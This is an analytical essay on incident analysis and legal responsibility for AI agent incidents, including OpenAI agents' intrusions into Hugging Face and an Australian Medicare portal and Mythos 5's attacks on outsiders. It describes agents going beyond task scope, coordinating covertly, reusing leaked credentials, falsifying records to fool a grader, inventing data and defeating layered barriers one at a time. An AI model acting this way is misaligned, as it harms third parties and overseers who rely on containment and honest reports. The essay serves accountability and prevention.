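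Root-cause analysis works backward from an accident to an underlying fault whose repair should prevent similar accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis of serious incidents but did not explain how to do it.

It is hard to know where to stop tracing causes. An investigator could trace the Hugging Face attack back to a flaw in the package server, then to the decision to run the test without monitoring the agents' reasoning, then to training that rewarded similar conduct. There is a good case that each was necessary, and which one the report calls the root cause may depend on the investigator's profession. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* warns that the assumptions behind an accident model shape what the analysis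 finds. Heinrich's model from the 1930s represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which mainly concern the person involved, so an investigator who uses it will probably conclude that a person was at fault.

Tracing causes is still worthwhile because one weakness can contribute to several failures. For example, anyone who repaired OpenAI's escape route, message board and shared login one by one would miss that all three involved the same package server.

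The psychologist James Reason proposed a model with no single root cause, comparing an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. AHRQ's *swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from a US health agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong part of the body. The surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and someone later checks the mark against the medical record in the operating room. Any one precaution can fail, but the patient is harmed only if all of them fail. The holes include both mistakes by the people on duty and what Reason calls latent conditions, such as a poor design or management decision, which can go unnoticed for years.

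Reason's Swiss cheese model fits AI agents imperfectly. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes in the model open and close at random, and the model draws attention to chance rather than deliberate action. But an agent looking for a way out searches for holes. If three independent barriers each stop 90% of attempts, a hazard that has to pass all three at once needs 1,000 attempts on average. An agent that can keep its position after passing each barrier needs an average of 10 attempts per barrier, or 30 in total. OpenAI's agents kept much of their progress by sharing credentials and exploits that worked.

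OpenAI concluded that each of its security aims needs several overlapping, independent controls. This is sound advice, but if an agent can attack the controls one at a time, they provide much less protection than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. A control that ends the run and revokes everything the agent has gained restores some of that protection, because the next attempt has to start again from the first control.

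In the engineer Nancy Leveson's account, safety is a problem of control, and accidents happen when a system does not enforce the limits that keep it safe. Whoever controls part of the system needs a way to act on it, feedback and an accurate understanding of how it works. An accident can therefore happen even when no part has broken. For example, OpenAI's agents built their first message board on a server that was storing files as intended. The shared server and the earlier training in collaboration were each reasonable, but together they connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart.

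Lemieux and Abouzeid draw on both Reason and Leveson, and find that every point where someone could have controlled the Hugging Face attack lacked effective control at the same time. Nothing monitored the agents' reasoning during the test. The package server let their traffic out. Hugging Face's own security software linked the early signals into a coherent picture of an attack, but did not raise the alert's priority or call the staff on duty.

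Leveson's approach is better than a search for a single root cause at explaining why OpenAI's repair of 6 July was not enough, because the leaders who approved the repair lacked feedback about the message board. It is weaker for choosing between explanations, because after any accident an investigator can say that some control was inadequate, including the developer's control over training. An alignment failure then becomes one more control failure, and someone still has to find out whether to change the model or its surroundings.

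### Whether many causes excuse everyone

If each of several conditions was necessary for a harm, changing any one of them would have prevented the whole harm. That gives each party less of an excuse, provided that it could have foreseen the danger and had a duty to act. This answers a possible objection that a long list of causes lets everyone escape blame, since the developer can point to the flawed software, the software company to the tester who relied on it, and the tester to the model.

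Some necessary causes can also be much easier to fix than others. Lemieux and Abouzeid look for the earliest point at which somebody could easily have intervened. In AISI's runs, they place it when the agent created fake identities, which the platform hosting the software project could have checked more carefully. They add that being able to prevent harm easily does not by itself create a duty to do so. The platform had not agreed to take part in AISI's test, so the easiest fix was not necessarily the fairest one to demand.

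Foreseeability can separate two decisions that contributed equally to the harm. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations that a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

Degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Suppose a manager lets a test continue and this turns out to be decisive, so the manager's degree of responsibility is 1. If the manager had reason to see only a 2% chance of this beforehand, and no chance of contributing in any other way, the degree of blame is 0.02. If warnings had raised that chance to 30%, it is 0.3. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July is harder to defend than its original choice of package server, because agents had already taken control of that server by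 July.

The calculation can use what the manager should have known instead of what they did know. Otherwise, people could reduce their blame by not reading warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

Causes also differ in how likely they are to recur elsewhere. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a review of engineering failures, reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes even when the events look different. For AI agents, investigators can look for conditions that persisted across incidents while others changed. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders through a connection that Anthropic's partner had left open by mistake, and again through one that AISI had opened on purpose. This suggests that repairing one test environment will not stop the model from attacking in another. But the partner's misconfigured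 environments also let three other models reach real systems, and retraining Mythos 5 would not have closed those connections.

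## Published schemes for classifying AI incidents

Investigators can find conditions that recur across incidents only if they record the same facts about each one. Several groups have published classification schemes, but the schemes sort incidents by different features, such as the cause, how the run ended, the harm or the strength of the evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion therefore gets a different label in each. Legislators have also written definitions, and a California official concluded that the intrusion did not meet his state's definition.

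### Sorting by cause

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew. Its two other risk areas are misuse, where a person deliberately causes harm with an AI system, and structural risks. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no one party could have prevented the harm by changing its own conduct or controls. The intrusion fits misalignment best, because agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it. Nobody asked for the attack, so it was not misuse. It was not a structural risk either, even though about 700 agents were involved, because OpenAI could have prevented it alone, for instance by keeping the agents apart.

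A case can belong to more than one of these areas, but none of them is containment. The paper treats barriers and monitoring as defences, so an analyst using only the four areas could classify the intrusion without mentioning the package server.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks collected from published frameworks, has separate entries for AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, systems with dangerous capabilities, and systems that lack capability or robustness. The intrusion fits all three, since the agents disregarded the limits of their task, found unknown flaws in software and misjudged how the scorer worked. However, a capability can be dangerous without being underestimated, since two companies could test the same dangerous model and only one might underestimate it.

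The repository also has a causal classification, which records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Kumar and colleagues note that MIT's incident tracker applies causal and risk categories to records from the AI Incident Database. Choosing between a human and an AI is awkward for the intrusion, because agents carried out the attack but staff had let the test continue after an alert. A record that names only one of them leaves out part of the explanation.

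Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of factor in every incident instead of choosing just one. They expect the factors to overlap. For example, a badly designed reward can count as a fault in the system or in the way someone defined the task. They recommend using whichever category helps find a fix.

| Factor | What it covers | In the Hugging Face intrusion | Records that help to identify it |
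|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training, standing instructions, harness | Rewards for out-of-scope conduct, earlier training in collaboration | System documentation, logs of changes to the model |
| Contextual | The task, the tools and the information available | Tasks that no model had solved, a shared package server, exposed credentials | Prompts, outside material the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
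| Cognitive | Errors in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | Decisions to continue after noting the limit, a false belief about the scorer | The agent's reasoning and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean observable flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. The term includes cases where an agent performs an undesirable task competently, so although the name is an odd fit, it covers an agent that knowingly breaks into a company.

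Their three categories are less useful for classifying the conduct of the people in charge. The decision to let the run continue on 27 June has no obvious place in the table. It would fit in the aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite as a precedent, whose four levels include unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Anyone who applies their framework to a developer's own tests should probably add those two levels.

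*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, separates where a risk entered, how the agent failed and what harm followed. This prevents an analyst from confusing a cause with its effect. But the laboratory's data sets give each unsafe recording only one primary label in each category. An annotator labelling the intrusion would have to decide whether the risk came from the agents' own reasoning or from messages they read, and whether the main harm was to privacy or to the integrity of Hugging Face's systems. Single labels make it easy to score an automatic monitor, which was the laboratory's purpose, but they are a poor basis for a list of repairs.

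### What investigators need to see

Most public databases can't support a detailed analysis of causes, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues recommend that every incident report identify the exact version of the model and describe the agent's tools. Developers should also keep fuller records for investigators who ask:

- activity logs, with the inputs and outputs of every component as well as the model's reasoning
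- system documentation, including changes to the training data, training methods and harness
- records of how the agent obtained access to each tool, what it tried to do with it and what errors it met

Investigators sometimes also need access to the model itself, with the same version and settings, to reconstruct the event. Anthropic could rerun its incidents with edited evidence because it had all of this. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion read the agents' reasoning, but their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose. They could therefore examine the contextual and cognitive factors much better than the system factors.

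Logs also have to be kept until someone discovers the incident they record. In 2025, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. OpenAI took 54 days to detect an incident of 18 June 2026 that involved an Australian statistics portal. If it had kept that agent's logs for only 30 days, they would have been deleted before it detected the incident. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer in settings where incidents are more likely or more severe, and hacking tests are clearly one such setting.

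### An audit of 22 incidents

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, sorts runs by how they end. On each attempt, an agent completes its task within scope, stops safely, causes an effect outside its scope (which Bouke calls an escape), or tries again.

Suppose that a task is impossible within scope, and that each attempt has a fixed chance *e* of ending in an escape and *g* of ending in a safe stop. If nobody interrupts the agent and it can keep trying indefinitely, then

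P(escape) = *e* / (*e* + *g*)

With *e* at 1% and *g* at 4%, the agent eventually escapes in 20% of runs. If it never stops, *g* is 0 and it is certain to escape, however small *e* is. An investigator judging how an incident came about therefore needs to know whether the task was possible and whether the agent had a way to stop.

Bouke searched for incidents between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026 in which a language-model agent used tools to cause, or try to cause, an effect beyond what its operator had sanctioned. Each incident needed a primary source, such as a report by the developer or a government institute. The search ended after two rounds in a row found nothing new. Of the 22 incidents that qualified, 12 happened in evaluations and only one, the deletion of a production database, happened in ordinary use.

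For each incident, Bouke recorded whether the task was feasible within scope, whether the agent persisted or stopped, what let the effect happen, how many agents took part, and when people detected and disclosed the incident. In six incidents, the agents could not complete the task within scope, and in nine, the reports did not establish whether they could. Thirteen reports stated that the agent had continued instead of stopping, and five gave no information on this.

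The entry for the Hugging Face intrusion lists an infeasible task, multiple agents and no safe stop. An open route to the internet, exposed or shared credentials, and permissions on a live system made the effect possible. The scheme allows several environmental causes at once, but it gives the whole event one value for stopping, which does not record that some agents had refused to join the attack.

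Bouke also found a new way to use two of OpenAI's figures. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, and the other 700 made up 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. This is good evidence that blocked tasks and unauthorised coordination were associated, but it does not show that the tasks were impossible. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the same warning about the benchmark, since a task that no tested model has solved may still have a solution.

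Feasibility was also the least reliable answer in the audit. A second person coded all 22 incidents without seeing the first set of answers.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did several agents coordinate? | 86% | 0.74 |
| Did the agent stop safely? | 77% | 0.62 |
| Was the task feasible within scope? | 55% | 0.33 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when two coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Most disagreements about feasibility arose because one coder inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The count of six is therefore less reliable than it looks. Better coding rules would only partly help, because the reports often lack the necessary information. Bouke recommends that future reports state whether the task was feasible and whether the agent had a working way to stop.

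In 20 of the audit's 22 incidents, the environment let the out-of-scope effect happen. This does not show that containment is nearly always to blame, because developers are much more likely to report an attempt that succeeded than one that a barrier blocked. Bouke points out that the reports do not give the number of blocked attempts, so nobody can use them to work out how much of the risk came from the agents and how much from their surroundings.

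### Realised harm and demonstrated capability

Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry separates events in which a real party suffered a consequence from those that only demonstrated what an agent or attacker could do. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. The registry lists this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

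A separate field records how each event came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, but this figure mainly reflects what people chose to disclose. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations with the same results, the figure would have fallen to 33%, even though the agents would have been no safer.

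Under these rules, the Hugging Face intrusion is a safety failure with realised harm in which the agent acted. AISI's test runs were a near miss and would probably count as a safety failure without realised harm. The distinction matters to the people affected, but it is weak evidence of the agents' dispositions. Mythos 5 would have had the same disposition even if the maintainer it targeted had accepted its malicious code.

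The registry also separates cases in which an agent acted from those in which someone attacked an AI system or a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of these judgements as debatable. Depending on how one resolves them, the share of agent-caused events with realised harm ranges from 27% to 42%. The researchers report no figure for agreement between coders because their second reviewer could see the original labels.

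The category "safety failure" doesn't specify a cause. It can include an agent that ignores its instructions, one that misunderstands them, and one that passes through an open barrier. Users of the registry therefore don't have to choose between alignment, containment and capability failure, but they also get no guidance if they want to.

### Who acted and why

Evidence that an agent carried out an attack can be strong while evidence of its reasons is weak. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore rate confidence that an autonomous agent performed the actions separately from confidence in the stated reason. They allow a high rating for the reason only with a controlled comparison or independent corroboration.

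| Incident | Who acted | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | High | Medium, contested |
| Anthropic's four incidents | High | Medium, revised |
| AISI's test runs | High | Medium, "mixed picture" |
| Probing of public data providers, three cases | High or medium | Medium |
| Collusion between pricing agents in an economic experiment | High | High |
| Blog post attacking a software maintainer | Low | Low |

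Of the 16 rows in their full table, 13 have an unqualified high rating for who acted, but only the pricing experiment has an unqualified high rating for why. The blog post is rated low on both because its source is the victim's account and the agent's operator was at first anonymous.

Anthropic's change of mind shows why the separation is useful. Between July and September, the company replaced its explanation of the incidents but did not have to revise its finding that its models had carried them out. A single rating of "confirmed" in July would have made the weak explanation seem as well supported as the finding about who acted, for which the evidence was strong.

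The medium ratings cover evidence that varies in quality. Anthropic tested its explanation by rerunning the models with edited evidence, while the explanations of the Hugging Face intrusion depend mainly on reading what the agents wrote. Lemieux and Abouzeid's notes of "contested" and "revised" show some of this difference, but readers who see only the ratings will miss it.

They also compare each incident with several explanations instead of choosing a single cause. They first record separately whether an action was authorised, who could see it, whether a human could have overruled it, whether it stayed in scope, whether the agent concealed it and whom it harmed. The same record can include both an alignment failure and a containment failure, each with its own level of confidence.

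### What the law makes reportable

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid give the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mostly by their effects and does not distinguish between failures of alignment, containment and capability. One part of the definition covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so a loss of control that hurts no one does not qualify under this part. Another covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarised as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

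The part closest to an alignment failure covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It might cover the OpenAI agents that tried to falsify their records, since a hacking test is not obviously designed to elicit deception. But those agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and it is debatable whether a grader counts as a control. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be another obstacle to applying it.

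Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI concluded that state reporting laws arguably did not apply and would have required very little information if they had. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly every incident they studied appears to fall outside SB 53.

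The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But a company's summary of its own risk assessment is a poor substitute for a report of a particular event.

*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill. OpenAI has also called for California to amend the law, SB 53, to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

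New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes the state's framework as inspired by California's. The amended act closely follows SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report. The version the legislature passed in 2025 came closer to making loss of control reportable in itself. It covered a model that autonomously did something other than what a user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Applying this wording to the intrusion would have revived the argument that the agents "only did what they were told".

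In the European Union, whether an incident must be reported also depends mainly on its effects. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" outcomes such as death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. This category fits the intrusion much better than California's definition does. It is less clear whether the rules cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although some of the attacking agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

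Under the European code, a developer addresses causes after the duty to report has arisen. The draft that Ezell and colleagues quote called for a root-cause analysis and "the chain of events that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident". This order makes sense because a developer can usually establish the effect long before the cause. Anthropic found its incidents on 24 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 8 August, more than three weeks before the company first changed its explanation. A report filed on time would have contained the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew, so a regulator would need a way to require a correction.

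However, reporting based on effects leaves out most near misses, such as AISI's test runs. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that "could plausibly lead" to an incident, and those runs fit it well. Lemieux and Abouzeid want reporting systems to count contained cases as well as failures. Unlike a list of harmful events, such a count would show how often barriers work and how often agents test them.

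## Which people and organisations are responsible

Reporting an incident to a regulator does not settle who is responsible for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. A person or machine can cause harm, deserve blame for it, owe compensation, or have a duty to prevent it from happening again. Suppose a gentle dog gets through a newly built fence and bites a visitor. The dog caused the injury, but few people would say it deserves moral blame. Its owner may have done nothing wrong either, yet in many places would have to compensate the visitor, while the builder would have to repair the fence.

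People who argue about whether OpenAI or its model was responsible for an attack are often answering different questions. A break-in at an Australian government website in June 2026 helps to separate these questions, because it did little immediate damage and much of the criticism was about what OpenAI's staff did afterwards.

### The Medicare portal case

OpenAI had set an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, reports that the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States).

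The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found that it could run instructions on the portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the site's blocks had clearly told the agent "no" and it found a way around them.

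OpenAI detected the break-in on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, about twelve weeks after the break-in. The email reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later. On 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident only on 19 September.

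The term "security vulnerability" accurately described the flaw in the agency's software but left out the conduct of OpenAI's agent. Services Australia handled the message as it would any other report of a flaw. When a ministerial adviser asked whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute, its head of cybersecurity replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and repairing the flaw. A message telling senior officials that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website would probably have reached ministers sooner.

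### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is justly to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.
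3. Nobody else has better control of it.
4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face the gap.

The first premise is too strict. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking can't predict whom they will hit, but deserves blame for taking the risk. Similarly, OpenAI needed to foresee only that an agent might break in somewhere when a website refused it data, not that it would attack Medicare. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a warning sign from 15 May, when an internal OpenAI model needed earnings data for a US county. It searched for leaked access keys, logged in with one, still failed to get the data and invented nine values. If staff noticed this before the Medicare break-in, they had good reason to expect something similar. If they did not, their responsibility depends on whether they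 should have been monitoring more closely.

Some harm may still be nobody's fault, because careful people can be the first to meet a new danger. The same is true of ordinary accidents, and in either case a court can order compensation or a regulator can require a repair.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias identified only part of the problem. Besides the gap in culpability, they describe gaps in moral accountability, where the people involved cannot explain a system's conduct to others; in public accountability, where officials cannot explain it to citizens; and in active responsibility, where people don't recognise or take up their duty to prevent harm. They argue that these gaps are real and can be solved. They propose designing the whole arrangement of technology and people so that it responds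 to human reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it.

In the Medicare case, the gap in public accountability was wide, because ministers could not explain a break-in they had not heard about. Complete logs and a rule for notifying victims would have helped officials explain the incident. Both are matters of design, so Lemieux and Abouzeid seem too pessimistic when they read the 2021 paper as showing that design can close only the gap in active responsibility.

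### An agent as the source of an act

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate causing a moral harm from being responsible for it. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count an artificial agent as the source of an act if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules it follows in doing so. They compare such an agent to a search-and-rescue dog, which can do good without being morally responsible. People can modify, disconnect or delete a harmful agent without deciding whether it has a mind.

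Blaming the agents in the Hugging Face attack would achieve little, because an agent has no money to pay compensation and does not choose its own training or permissions. This is so even if one accepts that some of them understood right and wrong, as they seemed to when they wrote that the attack was outside their scope and a few refused to join. Lemieux and Abouzeid adopt Floridi and Sanders's position and add that every corrective measure aimed at a model is really a duty of its developer.

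### What each party controlled and could foresee

Lemieux and Abouzeid use three roles from crime prevention to decide who has a duty to prevent another case. A handler controls the potential offender, a place manager controls the setting, and a guardian protects the target. They stress that having one of these roles does not establish blame or legal liability. The table applies the roles to the incidents of 2026 and adds what each party could have foreseen.

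| Party | Position | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Handler | Training, rewards, monitoring, rules for stopping a run | For OpenAI, further unauthorised internet use after the warnings of late May |
| Evaluation partner (the company that built Anthropic's exercises) | Place manager | Isolation of the test, statements of scope | That an open connection would expose real systems to a hacking agent |
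| Operator of the test (AISI) | Place manager, and handler during the run | Internet access, filters, instructions | Some misuse of the connection, though not its severity |
| Platform (Hugging Face, Services Australia) | Guardian | Its own software and alerts | Attacks in general, but not one from a developer's test |
| Person who exposed credentials | None assigned | Whether the credentials stayed secret and valid | That a stranger might use them |

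Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers the primary duty in most types of case, because developers are best placed to control their agents and because OpenAI failed to control its agents in the largest incident. OpenAI was also the operator in the Medicare case, so it had no testing partner to share that duty.

Anthropic's partner had the simpler task of making sure that the exercises were offline. An isolated environment would have protected outsiders whether or not the partner knew that Mythos 5 would explain away evidence that its targets were real. The partner could hardly have known this, since Anthropic's own audits had not revealed it. Anthropic could also have tested the connection, so they both had this duty.

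AISI relied on the developers' training to keep its agents within scope. The developers are therefore partly responsible for the outcome, but that does not excuse AISI's choice to rely on training alone. The same reasoning applies outside laboratories. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an Anthropic employee's agent that created other agents with old instructions, which bypassed permission checks. One of the new agents deleted other jobs, probably by accident. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the primary duty to the operator, who controls an agent's instructions and permissions.

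Platforms are responsible for protecting the data they hold, whether or not they want to be. Services Australia owed that duty to Australians, not to OpenAI. Citizens can therefore criticise the agency for keeping an outdated portal online, but OpenAI cannot use the portal's weakness as an excuse.

Whoever left working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset made a common mistake. Thieves look for exposed credentials, so misuse was foreseeable, though an attack by about 700 agents was not. This person may deserve a little blame, but it would be unfair to blame them in proportion to the size of the attack. Platforms can also reduce the danger by searching public files for leaked credentials and cancelling any they find.

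### Computer-misuse offences and the question of intent

Laws against hacking usually require a guilty state of mind. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, applies to a person who intends to gain access and knows it is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be prosecuted. As far as the published record shows, nobody at OpenAI knew until August that its agent was inside the Medicare portal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law. The federal police said only that they had begun no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

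Legal scholars have proposed ways to connect an agent's conduct to a guilty human or company. Gabriel Hallevy (2010) suggested treating the AI as an innocent instrument of the person who uses it, or holding people liable for offences that were a natural and probable consequence of their conduct. Mihailis Diamantis (2020) proposed treating a corporation's algorithms as part of its mind.

The classification could decide a case under Diamantis's approach. If an agent wrote that its target was out of scope and attacked anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew. If the agent sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, the company would have a defence. Under ordinary rules, a court would look at what the staff knew, and warnings they ignored would matter more than the agent's reasoning. Diamantis's approach would also give developers a reason to train agents not to write down their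 doubts.

In a California lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on a state law against accessing computers "knowingly and without permission". It also cites a rule, in force since January, that a defendant cannot escape liability by arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". Even with that rule, LASST has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

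The court may never reach that issue. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) notes that LASST does not claim to have been hacked. LASST says the attack forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

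### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Claims for compensation can succeed without proof of intent. In a negligence claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

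where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a monitor costs $50,000 and would prevent an accident costing $10 million. If the chance of the accident seems to be 0.1%, the expected loss is $10,000 and the developer may reasonably do without the monitor. If earlier warnings have raised the chance to 2%, the expected loss is $200,000 and leaving it out is negligent.

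The terms alignment, containment and capability do not appear in the formula. A developer can be careless in training a model, in sandboxing it or in estimating what it can do. But the classification affects what the claimant has to prove. A claimant can fairly easily show that a closed connection would have stopped an attack, but will find it much harder to show that different training would have. The claimant's lawyers will therefore often prefer to call the event a containment failure, even if the model's disposition contributed just as much.

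Negligence claims also need a loss that the law recognises. The Medicare break-in exposed aggregate statistics and file names, so the damage would be hard to price. Hugging Face had clearer costs, including the work of reconstructing the attack. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* says that the two companies resolved the matter by admitting Hugging Face to OpenAI's Trusted Access program, which did not determine who would pay next time. The article quotes a Cloud Security Alliance report on the "significant liability for negligence" that organisations could face if they fail to oversee their agents. Hugging Face later indicated that it would not sue, so no court has had to decide how its own security weaknesses would affect a claim.

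Some activities make a defendant liable for harm even if the defendant took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with explosives is the standard example in American law because it is uncommon and remains very dangerous even when done carefully. Testing hacking agents with weakened safeguards is similar in some ways. It is unusual, it can hurt outsiders, and the developer gets most of the immediate benefit. But this doctrine developed mainly for physical harm, and a developer could argue that proper isolation makes the tests safe.

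Under that argument, if the harm came from a containment failure that reasonable care would have prevented, the activity looks less like blasting and the claimant may have to prove negligence. If no amount of care can yet make the model stay within its limits or keep it contained, the case for strict liability is stronger. But once a court decides that strict liability applies, the classification no longer affects whether the defendant has to pay.

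Product liability fits the Replit deletion better than the Medicare case, because Replit supplied its agent to a customer, while OpenAI's Medicare agent was an internal system that it had not sold. Whether Replit's agent forgot the freeze or disregarded it would matter little if either made the agent less safe than a customer could reasonably expect. New European Union rules treat software as a product from December 2026, but only individuals can claim compensation under them, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not.

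### The October hearing and later inquiries

In September, OpenAI apologised for the Medicare break-in and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the incident should not have happened and that the company should have handled it better. According to Infobae, he said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in unexpected ways. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another case of improper access within 48 hours.

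OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that they could currently choose whether to do so (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The 30-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email may therefore have broken no reporting law, but people at OpenAI were responsible for it, and the agent's disposition cannot explain it.

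On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This wording covers both categories, so a company could not avoid reporting an attack by calling it a security matter rather than misaligned behaviour.

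Another recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it would apply when a company develops a model that engages in harmful conduct and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would apparently not have to prove that anyone knew about the attack. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Reasonable steps could include better training, barriers or tests, so a company could not escape liability by showing that only one of them had failed. But the proposal refers to the company that developed the model, so it might not cover an evaluation partner or a separate operator, even one that left the connection open.

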